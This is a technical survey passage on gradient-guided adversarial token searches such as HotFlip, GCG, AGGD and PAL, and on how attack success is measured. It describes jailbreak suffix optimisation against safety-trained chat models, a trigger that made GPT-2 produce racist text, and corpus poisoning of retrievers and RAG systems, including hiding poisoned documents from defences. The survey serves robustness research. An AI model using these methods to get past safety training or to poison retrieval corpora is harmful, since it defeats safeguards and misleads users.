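On the SNLI sentence pairs, adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence, the hypothesis, reduced the accuracy of a model called ESIM on entailment examples from 89.49% to 0.03%. The model's changed answers may not all be errors, because "nobody" can change what a sentence asserts. That objection is harder to make about "championship", which reduced the same accuracy to 0.83%.

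The SNLI triggers exploit shortcuts in the training data. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})},$$

which is high when a word appears with a class more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked highest of all the words for contradiction. An attacker can find such words by counting, without any gradients. Adding "no", another word with a high rank, reduced a second model's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.46% to 2.26%.

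Triggers were much less effective on contradiction examples, where the average drop was between 8 and 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this because it can't repeat the words of every premise.

A more recent experiment suggests that checking candidates by their exact loss can produce much of the attack's effect without gradients. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the attack on film reviews and allowed sentiment words in the trigger. The gradient-guided trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary and selected by their exact loss cut it to 11.3%. The gap was larger on negative reviews, where the gradient-guided search left 9.3% accuracy and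 the random search left 20.3%.

This was an easy test for random search, because the vocabulary contains many strongly negative words. The gradient trigger was "sucks lifeless lifeless", and starting a review with those words arguably makes it more negative. The gradient probably matters more when the rules exclude such words, as Wallace and colleagues' rules did.

### Using triggers against other models

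Wallace and colleagues found their SNLI triggers by averaging the gradients of two models, then tested them on a third model not used in the search. The trigger "nobody" reduced the third model's accuracy on entailment examples from 90.88% to 0.50%. All three models were trained on the same dataset, so they had presumably learned the same shortcuts, which makes this a favourable case for transfer.

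Transfer was less reliable on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about paragraphs. The attacker put a chosen answer inside the trigger and counted a success only if the model returned exactly that answer. The table shows how often models answered "where" questions with "new york". The search used the gradient of one BiDAF model (a question-answering network) or the average gradient of two. The other three columns are models the search did not use.

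| Text added to the paragraph | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "new york" alone | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Trigger from one BiDAF model | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Trigger from two BiDAF models | 42.9% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

Using two models made the trigger slightly worse on BiDAF but much better on the ELMo version, which suggests that the first trigger relied partly on quirks of one model. Every word deleted from the trigger also weakened the attack on BiDAF, but Wallace and colleagues queried the ELMo model after each deletion and found a shorter trigger that worked better on that model, succeeding 51.3% of the time.

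They also optimised a trigger to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text. With this trigger, the smallest version (117 million parameters) made explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples, and a version three times as large did so in 58%.

### AutoPrompt, GCG and AGGD

Three later searches also combine HotFlip's score with an exact check, but choose different flips to recheck.

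*AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) studies what masked language models, which fill in blanks in a text, learn before they are trained for a specific task. For example, the method adds trigger tokens and a blank after a film review, and searches for tokens that make the model fill the blank with a word indicating the right sentiment. It uses the same gradient-based estimate as an attack, but to increase the probability of the correct answer instead of decreasing it.

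A model called RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly with the tokens "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", compared with 85.2% with a prompt that the researchers wrote themselves. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. A search can produce nonsense even when it is meant to make a model more accurate, because the score doesn't measure readability.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG). Researchers have used it to find suffixes that make safety-trained chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. GCG is close to AutoPrompt, and Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, attribute its success to "subtle modifications" of the earlier method. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) developed *Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*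 (AGGD) to attack document search.

All three begin an iteration with one forward and one backward pass to get the estimates, and then proceed as follows:

| Step | AutoPrompt | GCG | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose positions | One trigger position | Every position | Every position |
| Shortlist flips | The $k$ best-scoring tokens at that position | A random sample of $B$ flips from the $k$ best at each position | The $n/m$ best at each of $m$ positions |
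| Measure the exact loss | All $k$ flips | All $B$ flips | All $n$ flips |
| Update the text | Keep the best prompt | Make the best flip in the sample | Make the best flip if it lowers the loss, or move to lower-ranked flips |
| Forward passes per iteration | $k + 1$ | $B + 1$ | $n + 1$ |

AutoPrompt measures the exact loss on a different batch of examples from the one used to compute the gradient, which presumably reduces the risk of choosing a token that suits only the first batch. Shin and colleagues tried candidate sets of 10 and 100 tokens on film reviews. After each iteration they tested the prompt on separate development data, and they kept the best prompt from the whole search.

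AutoPrompt's main weakness is that it picks a position before checking any flips. If the token there is already good, AutoPrompt may run the model $k$ times without finding an improvement, even if an excellent flip is available one position away. GCG avoids this by sampling flips from all positions.

*Talking Nonsense* (2024) lists 20 tokens, $k = 256$, $B = 256$ and 1,000 iterations as typical settings for GCG. In each iteration, the gradient shortlists $20 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ flips, and the search computes the exact loss for 256 of them, or 5%. With a vocabulary of 32,000, checking every flip would take about 640,000 forward passes per iteration, 2,500 times as many. Even with the shortlist, the whole search takes more than 250,000 forward passes. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) identifies these rechecks as the main use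 of computation and focuses on reducing it.

GCG makes the best flip in its sample even when all the sampled flips raise the loss, which lets it leave a text that no single flip would improve. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) keeps the algorithm but adds warm starts, so the search doesn't begin from an arbitrary text. It also experiments with removing some tokens from the vocabulary.

AGGD has no random step. Su and colleagues used passages of 30 tokens and a candidate set of 150, so the search first checks the top five tokens at every position. If none of these 150 flips lowers the loss, the next iteration checks the tokens ranked sixth to tenth, then the next five, and so on. Once a flip lowers the loss, the search makes it, computes a new gradient and returns to the top five.

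With $k = 256$ and $B = 256$ on the same passage, GCG would sample 256 of 7,680 possible flips, which on average would include only about five of AGGD's 150. Most of the flips GCG rechecked would have much lower estimates. This is a disadvantage if the gradient's ranking is good, but random sampling makes the search less dependent on that ranking.

Su and colleagues compared AGGD's candidate sets with those of a search that takes the top 150 tokens at one random position. On 400 random passages, they pooled the candidates from these two methods and from random selection. AGGD's set contained the best candidate in the pool more than 85% of the time, while the single-position set contained it less than 13% of the time. This supports spreading the rechecks across positions, at least on Contriever, the retrieval model they used.

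### Checking that a trigger survives as text

These searches change tokens directly, but an attacker usually has to submit text, so the problem that Michel and colleagues had with pieces of words recurs. For example, a search might put the tokens "un" and "able" side by side. They decode to "unable", which the model's software may encode as a single token. The search would then have computed the exact loss for an input that the model never receives.

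To check for this, the search decodes the sequence into text, re-tokenises it and compares the two sequences. If the sequences differ, the search can discard the candidate or continue with the new sequence and measure its loss. Wallace and colleagues re-tokenised the trigger after each replacement when they attacked GPT-2. They found that the problem rarely affected the search because their triggers had only three to six pieces.

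Longer triggers have more boundaries where neighbouring tokens can merge. If each boundary had an independent 2% chance of changing, a six-token trigger would fail the check about 10% of the time and a 20-token trigger about 32% of the time. The trigger's first and last tokens can also merge with the surrounding text, so the safest check covers the whole input. An attacker who can submit token numbers directly doesn't need this check.

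### Poisoning a document search

Dense retrievers are a practical target for these searches. A dense retriever turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. Many chatbots use one to find documents before answering. In a corpus poisoning attack, the attacker adds passages to the retriever's collection, such as a public wiki, and tries to make the retriever return them for as many queries as possible.

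If $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the encoders for queries and passages, the attacker looks for a passage $a$ that maximises the average match with a set of sample queries:

$$\underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i=1}^{|Q|} E_q(q_i) \cdot E_p(a).$$

Since $E_p(a)$ is the same in every term, the sum equals $\bar{q} \cdot E_p(a)$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the query vectors. The attacker can compute this average once, so each recheck takes one forward pass on the passage, however many queries there are. The objective doesn't require the passage to make sense, so the flips can replace any token.

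Su and colleagues added one 30-token passage to a collection of 10,000 and counted how often it appeared among the top 20 results for new queries from Natural Questions (NQ) and MS MARCO, two question-answering datasets. All three searches ran for 2,000 steps and rechecked 150 flips per step, but the random search chose them without using the gradient.

| Retriever | NQ: AGGD | NQ: HotFlip | NQ: random | MS MARCO: AGGD | MS MARCO: HotFlip | MS MARCO: random |
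|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 80.92 | 65.68 | 31.00 | 93.60 | 76.16 | 49.42 |
| Contriever | 92.50 | 91.08 | 80.24 | 85.47 | 83.72 | 66.86 |
| Contriever-MS | 63.45 | 58.43 | 32.50 | 24.42 | 22.67 | 13.95 |
| DPR-mul | 6.88 | 5.40 | 3.70 | 12.79 | 9.88 | 6.40 |
| DPR-nq | 2.19 | 2.03 | 1.66 | 5.23 | 5.81 | 2.91 |

Against ANCE, AGGD's success rate was higher than HotFlip's by 15.24 percentage points on NQ and 17.44 points on MS MARCO. On the other retrievers the gains were small, and on DPR-nq with MS MARCO, HotFlip did slightly better. Each figure is an average of four runs that sometimes varied widely, so many of the small differences could be due to chance. The choice of retriever mattered more than the choice of search. Even random search succeeded against Contriever on 80% of NQ queries, while no search exceeded 3% on DPR-nq.

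The method labeled "HotFlip" in this table picks a random position, takes the 150 best-scoring tokens there and keeps the one with the best exact loss, much as AutoPrompt does. The 2017 HotFlip algorithm compares all positions and doesn't recheck its choice. Because the table's version already includes an exact check, the 15- and 17-point gains are evidence for choosing positions better, not for adding such a check.

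This version of HotFlip can also get stuck. If no shortlisted token helps at any position, it keeps choosing positions at random and retesting the same tokens. AGGD moves on to lower-ranked tokens, which may explain part of its advantage on ANCE.

An attacker can succeed more often by adding more passages. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), Zhong and colleagues reached a success rate above 94% in 2023 with 50 passages from a HotFlip-based search. To attack a system that answers questions or checks facts, a passage must be retrieved and must also mislead the model that reads it. When Su and colleagues used AGGD in PoisonedRAG, an attack with both aims, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer on 97% of NQ questions, compared with 96% for HotFlip.

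All the retrievers in the table belong to the BERT-based generation. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues found in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) that newer retrievers built on large language models are more resistant to white-box poisoning. Passages optimised against one retriever were also largely ineffective when used unchanged against another.

This doesn't make newer systems safe from stronger searches. Ben-Tov and Sharif observe that poisoning attacks still mostly use older algorithms, although they solve the same optimisation problem as attacks on chat models. They successfully attacked a proprietary OpenAI retrieval model with a gradient-free, black-box search developed for chat models.

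*CamoDocs* uses HotFlip's score to hide poisoned documents instead of making them easier to retrieve. Some defences look for documents whose vectors lie close together, so the attack's loss is the average distance between the document vectors and their centre, and it flips tokens to increase that distance. For each randomly chosen position, it takes the tokens with the best HotFlip scores, keeps those that a small language model rates most fluent, and selects among them by exact loss. The fluency check comes before the exact check because the highest-scoring tokens tend to be rare words that don't fit the context.

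A language model writes the false claims in these documents, and the flips change only the harmless text around them. Across seven defences, the attack made GPT-5.4-mini give the chosen wrong answer 61.80% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 55.09% of the time. The attack found its flips using ANCE, while the system under attack used Contriever, so it didn't need the actual retriever's gradients.

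Researchers also use the score to test defences. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) evaluates two retrieval defences against a HotFlip-style attack that adds its tokens in one part of a document and against a variant that spreads them throughout. The variant is a useful test because a defence might otherwise rely on detecting a single block of nonsense.

### Other uses in 2026

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a HotFlip-style search to measure how badly language models handle a worst-case change. The search picks positions at random, shortlists 50 tokens for each, and applies the best replacement only if it makes the model worse at predicting the text. For every replacement, a control text gets a random token at the same position, so any difference in damage comes from the choice of token. A search that also chose where to edit could presumably do more damage.

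*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) looks for edits that make a text harder to translate while keeping it fluent. Asking a language model to write difficult sentences is simpler, but it gives no gradient for each position. Gradients let the search combine measures of difficulty and fluency in one loss. Other researchers have used related searches to check whether models have memorised their training data and to recover the prompt behind a generated image. Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit includes more than 40 such procedures.

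The score has worked less well for protecting a model's written reasoning (its "reasoning traces") from competitors who train a cheaper "student" model on it without permission. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, the final answers must stay correct. The HotFlip version flips 30 tokens in each trace, using the gradients of a substitute student, Qwen2.5-3B.

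These flips had a limited effect on what students learned. The researchers suspect that 30 flips were too few, because another gradient method worked better and changed more than 100 tokens per trace on average. That method moves the embeddings and then rounds them to real tokens. Asking a language model to rewrite the traces in dense technical language worked better still. After training on the rewritten solutions to school mathematics problems, one student answered 13.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 74.9% after training on the originals.

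The HotFlip version also chose its flips by the estimate alone. An exact check would take much more computation than in the other searches, because it depends on the student's loss after training. To measure it for a single flip, the researchers would have to train the substitute student on the altered trace and then test it.

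## How accurately the gradient predicts the effect of a swap

The first-order estimate uses the slope of the loss at the current token's embedding, so it tends to become less reliable the farther the replacement token's embedding is from the current one.

### Why the error grows with distance

Suppose that moving an embedding a distance $z$ in some direction changes the loss by

$$z - z^2.$$

The slope at the start is 1, so the first-order estimate for a move of length $z$ is $z$. Suppose two tokens lie in this direction, one at $z = 0.4$ and the other at $z = 2$. For the nearer token, the estimated change is +0.4 and the true change is +0.24. For the farther token, the estimated change is +2 and the true change is −2. An attacker who wants to raise the loss and trusts the estimate will choose the farther token and lower the loss instead.

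The error in this example is $z^2$. The farther token is five times as far away, so its estimate is five times as large, but its error is 25 times as large (4 compared with 0.16). More generally, if the loss is smooth and $v = e_b - e_a$ is the jump from the old embedding to the new one, Taylor's theorem limits the error:

$$\left| J(e_b) - J(e_a) - v \cdot \nabla J \right| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \lVert v \rVert^2,$$

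where $M$ is the greatest curvature of the loss between the two embeddings (2 in the example). This is only an upper limit, and a distant flip can have an accurate estimate if the loss happens to be nearly straight on the way there.

In the earlier two-word film-review model, the gradient estimates got the sizes of the effects wrong but ranked the swaps correctly, and the attacker needed only the ranking. Here the ranking is wrong too. Choosing the highest of tens of thousands of estimates makes this worse, because the attacker will tend to pick swaps whose effect the gradient overstates.

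### Why long embeddings score highly

Within one position, the ranking depends only on the dot product of the new embedding and the gradient, which reflects the embedding's length as well as its direction:

$$e_b \cdot \nabla J = \lVert e_b \rVert \, \lVert \nabla J \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A token with a long embedding can therefore outscore one that is better aligned with the gradient.

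For example, let the gradient be (1, 0) and the current token's embedding be (0, 1). Token $p$ is at (1, 1), so the jump to it is (1, 0), which has length 1 and points exactly along the gradient. Token $q$ is at (3, 5), so the jump to it is (3, 4), which has length 5 and a cosine of only 0.6 with the gradient. The scores are 1 for $p$ and 3 for $q$, so the attacker picks $q$. If the loss were linear, $q$ would be the right choice because it would raise the loss three times as much. But $q$ is also five times as far away, so the limit on the error in its score is 25 times as high for the same curvature.

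### Staying close, or ranking by direction

One remedy is to consider only nearby tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, do this in a search for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that make a language model behave strangely. A typical sign is that the model fails when asked to repeat the token. The search looks for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction as uncertain as possible, measured by its entropy. From a starting token, it works as follows:

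1. Compute the entropy and its gradient at the current token.
2. Take the 32 unchecked tokens whose embeddings are nearest, and estimate the entropy of each with the first-order formula.
3. Run the model on the eight with the highest estimates, and test whether they are glitch tokens.
4. Continue from whichever of the eight has the highest measured entropy.

Across ten models, a gradient-guided search limited to nearby tokens found an average of 612 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 it tested, compared with 554 for Magikarp, an earlier method that looks for unusual embeddings. The search generally did worse as the neighbourhood grew, and it found far fewer glitch tokens when it considered the whole vocabulary. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the Taylor estimate being less accurate for tokens farther away.

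That is plausible, but clustering could also explain the result. Glitch tokens often cluster in the embedding space, according to work on another detection method, so a search that stays near one may find others even if the gradient doesn't help. An attack on a classifier would be a cleaner test of the gradient, since there is less reason to expect useful replacements to cluster.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, tried a softer version of the remedy on suffix attacks against chat models. For each replacement, they add a penalty proportional to the length of the jump. Their attack lowers the loss, so lower scores are better:

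$$\text{score}(i, b) = e_b \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J + \lambda \lVert e_b - e_i \rVert.$$

They measured how well the scores agreed with the true changes in loss, using a concordance coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It was 0.044 with the gradient alone and 0.285 with $\lambda = 10$. Both figures cover only the tokens that the gradient had already shortlisted. They show that the gradient is a poor guide to which of those tokens to try first, but not that it is useless across the whole vocabulary.

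The attack results fit this. GCG samples uniformly from its shortlist, and on Llama 2-7B with 64 rechecks per step it reached an average loss of 0.350. When Li and colleagues avoided repeats and sampled mostly from the top of the gradient's ranking, the loss barely changed, at 0.347. Adding the distance penalty lowered the loss to 0.268 and raised the success rate from 59.2% to 66.0%. Tripling the penalty's strength removed most of that gain, presumably because it excluded useful distant tokens. Across five models, the full method succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GCG.

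A search can also rank replacements by the cosine between the jump and the gradient, which ignores the length of the jump. In the example above, this picks $p$ over $q$. It removes the advantage of long embeddings, but it doesn't limit distance. The tokens at $z = 0.4$ and $z = 2$ lie in the same direction, so they rank equally. The search would also need some preference for short jumps.

There is less evidence for giving priority to direction when selecting tokens. Li and colleagues tested TAO-Attack, a 2026 method that does this, and it succeeded 66.7% of the time on the same five models. On a second set of requests and four models, it succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 53.4% for GCG and 59.0% for the distance penalty method. TAO-Attack also uses a different loss, so these figures don't isolate the effect of ranking by direction.

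### How often the top-ranked flip is the best one

In their work on poisoning document search, Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of flips with the true ranking. The flip ranked first by the gradient was actually the best 9% of the time, and the best flip was in the gradient's top ten 58% of the time.

A search that accepts the top estimate without checking it, as the original HotFlip does, would therefore miss the best flip about ten times out of eleven. Rechecking the top ten candidates would find it more often than not. Both are far better than chance. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, Su and colleagues' illustrative size, a random pick would be the best token 0.003% of the time. An attacker would have to recheck almost 19,000 random tokens for a 58% chance of finding it.

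Cardoso and colleagues instead measured how often a highly ranked flip improves the text at all. For each of 50 internal features of Gemma 2 2B, they took the saved steps of one GCG run that had ended well and one that had ended badly. At each step they sampled 64 flips from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and recorded which ones activated the feature more strongly than the current prompt did.

The improving flips were spread almost evenly over those 1,024 ranks, so a token near the top was barely more likely to help than one near the bottom. However, the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks, so the ordering is still useful to an attacker who wants a large improvement.

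The even spread is weaker evidence against the gradient than it seems, because all the sampled flips came from the best 0.4% of its ranking of Gemma 2's vocabulary, which has about 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better ranks improved the prompt more often. The gradient seems reasonably good at narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist but poor at ranking the tokens within it, which agrees with the low concordance that Li and colleagues measured there.

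Cardoso and colleagues also tried replacements drawn from the language model's next-token predictions. Many of the helpful ones had very good gradient ranks, but a noticeable group, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had very bad ones. A search that draws only on the gradient's shortlist would never try that group. Their search, ADAPT, therefore takes about half its replacements from the gradient and half from the model's predictions. It produced stronger activations than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features, though it also starts from better prompts, which it finds by beam search.

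### Fourteen searches with the same amount of computation

Rank measurements describe single flips. To measure how much the gradient helps over a whole search, researchers have to compare searches that use it with searches that don't, giving each the same resources. Ben-Tov and Sharif published the largest such comparison in June 2026.

The comparison covered 14 optimisers on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. Each run started with 20 random tokens placed after a request that the model should refuse, and the optimiser adjusted those tokens to make a compliant opening to the answer as likely as possible. With 15 requests and three random seeds, each optimiser had 45 runs on each model. Each run could use at most $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, roughly what one GCG run uses with its original settings.

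For each request and seed, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each reached, and averaged the ranks. A difference of more than 1.48 between two averages counted as significant. In the table, "middle" means below MAC and above the trailing methods.

| Optimiser | Where its changes come from | Alternatives compared by exact loss per step | Mean rank or place |
|---|---|---|---|
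| PAL | Gradient | 128 | About 3 |
| MAC | Gradient, combined with those of earlier steps | 256 | About 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | About 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers in place of the gradient | 32 | About 5 |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient | 512 | Middle |
| ARCA | Gradient averaged over 32 samples | 512 | Middle |
| GASLITE | Gradient averaged over 10 samples | 256 for each of 7 flips | Middle |
| Random Search | Random changes to a block of tokens | 128 | Middle, below RAL |
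| QCG | Random flips to the best texts so far | 1,024 | Middle, below RAL |
| BEAST | The target model's next-token predictions | 225 | Trailing |
| AdvDecoding | Another model's next-token predictions | 960 | Trailing |
| GBDA | A continuous mixture of tokens | None until the end | Trailing |
| PEZ | A continuous copy of the prompt | None | Trailing |
| HotFlip | Gradient | None | Last |

HotFlip did significantly worse than every other method. Each of its steps needs only a forward and a backward pass, while a GCG step also needs 512 forward passes to recheck candidate swaps. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, HotFlip could take around 170 steps with the compute GCG uses for one. Evidently, computing the gradient more often doesn't make up for never checking what a flip does.

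BEAST and AdvDecoding ranked low partly because they build the trigger one token at a time and stop when it is complete, in some cases after using less than a tenth of the allowance. With smaller allowances they ranked higher, but still behind PAL, MAC and RAL.

The order was fairly stable under other conditions. PAL came first and HotFlip last at all three smaller allowances tested, and the ranking by loss was close to the ranking by judged success. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on document poisoning against four embedding models. PAL, MAC and GCG led again, with mean ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14, although the differences among the three were not significant in this test.

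### What the gradient itself contributes

RAL is PAL with a random tensor in place of the gradient, so its shortlist is arbitrary and all its progress comes from measuring the exact loss and keeping the swaps that lower it. In the table, it roughly matches GCG, the standard gradient search for this task. An attacker without gradients can therefore achieve most of what GCG achieves here, as long as they can measure the loss.

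The gradient still has some value. PAL, which uses it, was about two ranks ahead of RAL, which doesn't, and that gap exceeds the 1.48 needed for significance. PAL was also about a rank and a half ahead of GCG, which uses gradients too. Measured in ranks, changing the details of a gradient search therefore mattered about three-quarters as much as having a gradient at all, but ranks don't show how far apart the losses were.

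Even the comparison between PAL and RAL doesn't fully isolate the gradient's effect, because PAL rechecks 128 candidates per step and RAL only 32. With the same computation, RAL takes about four times as many steps as PAL and about 16 times as many as GCG. RAL may match GCG partly because GCG uses too much computation on each step. Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly took each method's settings from its original paper and didn't tune them for this task, so a retuned RAL or GCG could perform differently.

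Su and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on document search, because their gradient search and random search rechecked the same number of flips. On Natural Questions, using the gradient more than doubled the success rate against ANCE. It added much less against Contriever, which random search usually fooled anyway, and almost nothing against DPR-nq, which no search fooled often. How much the gradient helps therefore depends heavily on the target, and it seems to help least where an attack is either very easy or nearly impossible.

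The gradient can be thousands of times better than chance at finding the best flip and yet add little to a search, probably because a search rarely needs the best flip. If 5% of all flips would lower the loss, a random sample of 32 contains at least one of them 81% of the time. If only 0.5% would, the figure drops to 15%, and most steps find no improvement. If this explanation is right, the gradient should matter most when improvements are rare, such as late in a search or when strict substitution constraints leave few options.

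In HotFlip's original use, an attacker who may change only two or three characters of a news item can't make up for a weak flip with hundreds of later ones, so each choice matters more. Ben-Tov and Sharif's result applies to triggers whose tokens the search can replace any number of times. It doesn't show that gradients contribute little when only a few edits are allowed.

### Optimising a mixture of tokens

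The searches above all jump from one real text to another. GBDA, a method from 2021, instead lets each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens. The model receives the corresponding blend of embeddings,

$$\tilde{e}_i = \sum_{b \in V} \pi_{ib}\, e_b,$$

where the weights $\pi_{ib}$ at each position are positive and add up to 1. The weights can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works and every step stays within the range where the gradient is accurate. At the end, the attacker draws real tokens according to the weights.

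That last step can fail because a good mixture may not be close to any good text. In the $z - z^2$ example, suppose the only real tokens are the current one at $z = 0$ and another at $z = 2$. A mixture of 75% of the first and 25% of the second lies at $z = 0.5$, where the loss is 0.25 higher, the maximum increase in that direction. But keeping the current token leaves the loss unchanged and swapping to the other lowers it by 2, so neither helps the attacker.

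GBDA reduces this problem by using the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the weights during optimisation and pushes each sampled mixture towards a single token. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's setup, GBDA averaged over ten such samples per step, then drew 100 complete triggers and kept the one with the lowest loss.

PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), keeps a continuous copy of the prompt but never computes the gradient there. At each step it rounds the copy $P$ to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the copy:

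$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\, \nabla_{P'} J(P'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. This overcomes the rounding problem from the earlier example, in which a small step from "d" towards "t" rounded straight back to "d". In PEZ the small steps accumulate in the copy. After 21 of them in the same direction, the copy passes the midpoint and rounds to "t".

However, as long as the text still rounds to the same tokens, every step uses the same gradient, taken at "d". The search measures the loss at "t" only after it has moved there. PEZ therefore still has the weakness of the first-order estimate, because it uses a slope measured at one token to decide on a jump to another.

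In the June 2026 comparison, both methods were in the trailing group. They did better than HotFlip but worse than most of the searches that recheck discrete flips, including RAL, which uses a random shortlist. Smooth optimisation seems to be a poor substitute for comparing actual flips by their exact loss.

### Predicting the gradient without a backward pass

If a rough gradient is enough, it may not be necessary to compute the real one. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace the backward pass with a linear formula,

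$$\hat{g} = A h + b,$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, meaning the numbers that one of the model's inner layers produces during an ordinary forward pass. They fit $A$ and $b$ by regression on examples for which they have computed the true gradient.

The training data for the version that works with GCG came from running the normal attack for 25 steps on 80 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saving every suffix. Adding seven randomly altered copies of each suffix brought the total to 16,640 examples. The new attack uses $\hat{g}$ to shortlist flips and still selects the final one by its exact loss.

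Ciosek and colleagues also tested predicted gradients in attacks that move the embeddings directly and so produce no real text. These attacks follow the gradient for a set number of steps without comparing alternatives. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, with the embedding attack run for ten steps.

| Model | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient | Embedding attack, exact gradient | Embedding attack, predicted gradient |
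|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

With GCG, the predicted gradient did about as well as the exact one, with all differences within the margin of error. In the embedding attack, it did far worse. The attacks used separately fitted predictors and slightly different sets of requests, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Gradient errors add up when nothing corrects them, and GCG corrects them by rechecking at every step.

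The predictions were quite poor. In a controlled test of the embedding attack on Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine similarity between predicted and exact gradients was 0.33 to 0.43, and the signs of their entries agreed 59% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ciosek and colleagues argue that GCG only needs the prediction to put enough useful flips in the shortlist.

RAL's performance suggests that a random shortlist might have done nearly as well. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because its random baseline attaches one random suffix to each request and never searches. That baseline succeeded 5.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B. A version of GCG that drew its shortlist at random and kept the rechecks would show how much the predicted gradient adds.

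The new method processed requests 1.5 to 3 times as fast as ordinary GCG. This is surprising, because rechecking candidate swaps takes up most of GCG's computation. If each step rechecks 512 swaps, as in the original version, the backward pass accounts for less than 1% of the arithmetic. Much of the speedup may therefore come from how the two programs use memory and hardware.

An attacker also has to fit a new predictor for each model, objective and type of request. In the controlled embedding test, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after about 1,300 to 2,100 attacked requests. It is therefore better suited to large-scale robustness testing than to a single attack.

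## How attack success is measured

The success rates quoted so far measure different things. HotFlip's 98% on news items counts any wrong answer as a success. The 41.5% for synonym swaps on film reviews counts only changes that people accepted. AGGD's 81% against a document search is a share of queries, not of attacked texts.

### Success rate and accuracy

Suppose a model classifies $C$ of $N$ test inputs correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify $F$ of those $C$. Then

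$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{F}{C}, \qquad \text{after-attack accuracy} = \frac{C - F}{N}.$$

The success rate leaves out inputs that the model already gets wrong, since attacking them gains nothing. After-attack accuracy covers the whole test set. Morris and colleagues give much the same definitions.

For example, a model might classify 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly. An attack then fools it on 630 of those 900, and people judge that 252 of the 630 altered texts (40%) kept their meaning.

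| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 630 / 900 | 70% |
| After-attack accuracy | 270 / 1,000 | 27% |
| Valid success | 252 / 900 | 28% |
| After-attack accuracy, counting only valid successes | 648 / 1,000 | 64.8% |
| Successes as a share of the whole test set | 630 / 1,000 | 63% |
| All errors after the attack | 730 / 1,000 | 73% |

If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test examples correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 630 of those 900, a paper could report the attack's success rate as 63%, 70% or 73%. The rate is 63% as a share of all 1,000 examples and 70% as a share of the 900 the model originally classified correctly. It is 73% if the paper counts the model's 100 original errors as successes and divides by all 1,000 examples.

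After-attack accuracy equals the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate, here $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. It therefore depends on both the model's robustness and its original accuracy. Suppose a second model classifies only 750 inputs correctly, and the attack fools it on 480 of them. Its after-attack accuracy is also 27%, but the success rate is 64%. The second model looks more robust if judged by success rate but not by after-attack accuracy, so it helps to report both, along with the original accuracy.

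Success is measured slightly differently for universal triggers, because the attacker usually adds the same words to every input, including those the model already gets wrong, and this may correct some of the errors. One trigger cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The trigger must therefore have fooled the model on at least 66% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly, and on more if it also corrected some errors.

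### Requiring a confident error

An attack can also have to produce a wrong answer with at least a set confidence $c$. For $n$ attacked inputs, with $x_i'$ as the altered text and $\hat{y}_i$ as the model's answer to it, the success rate becomes

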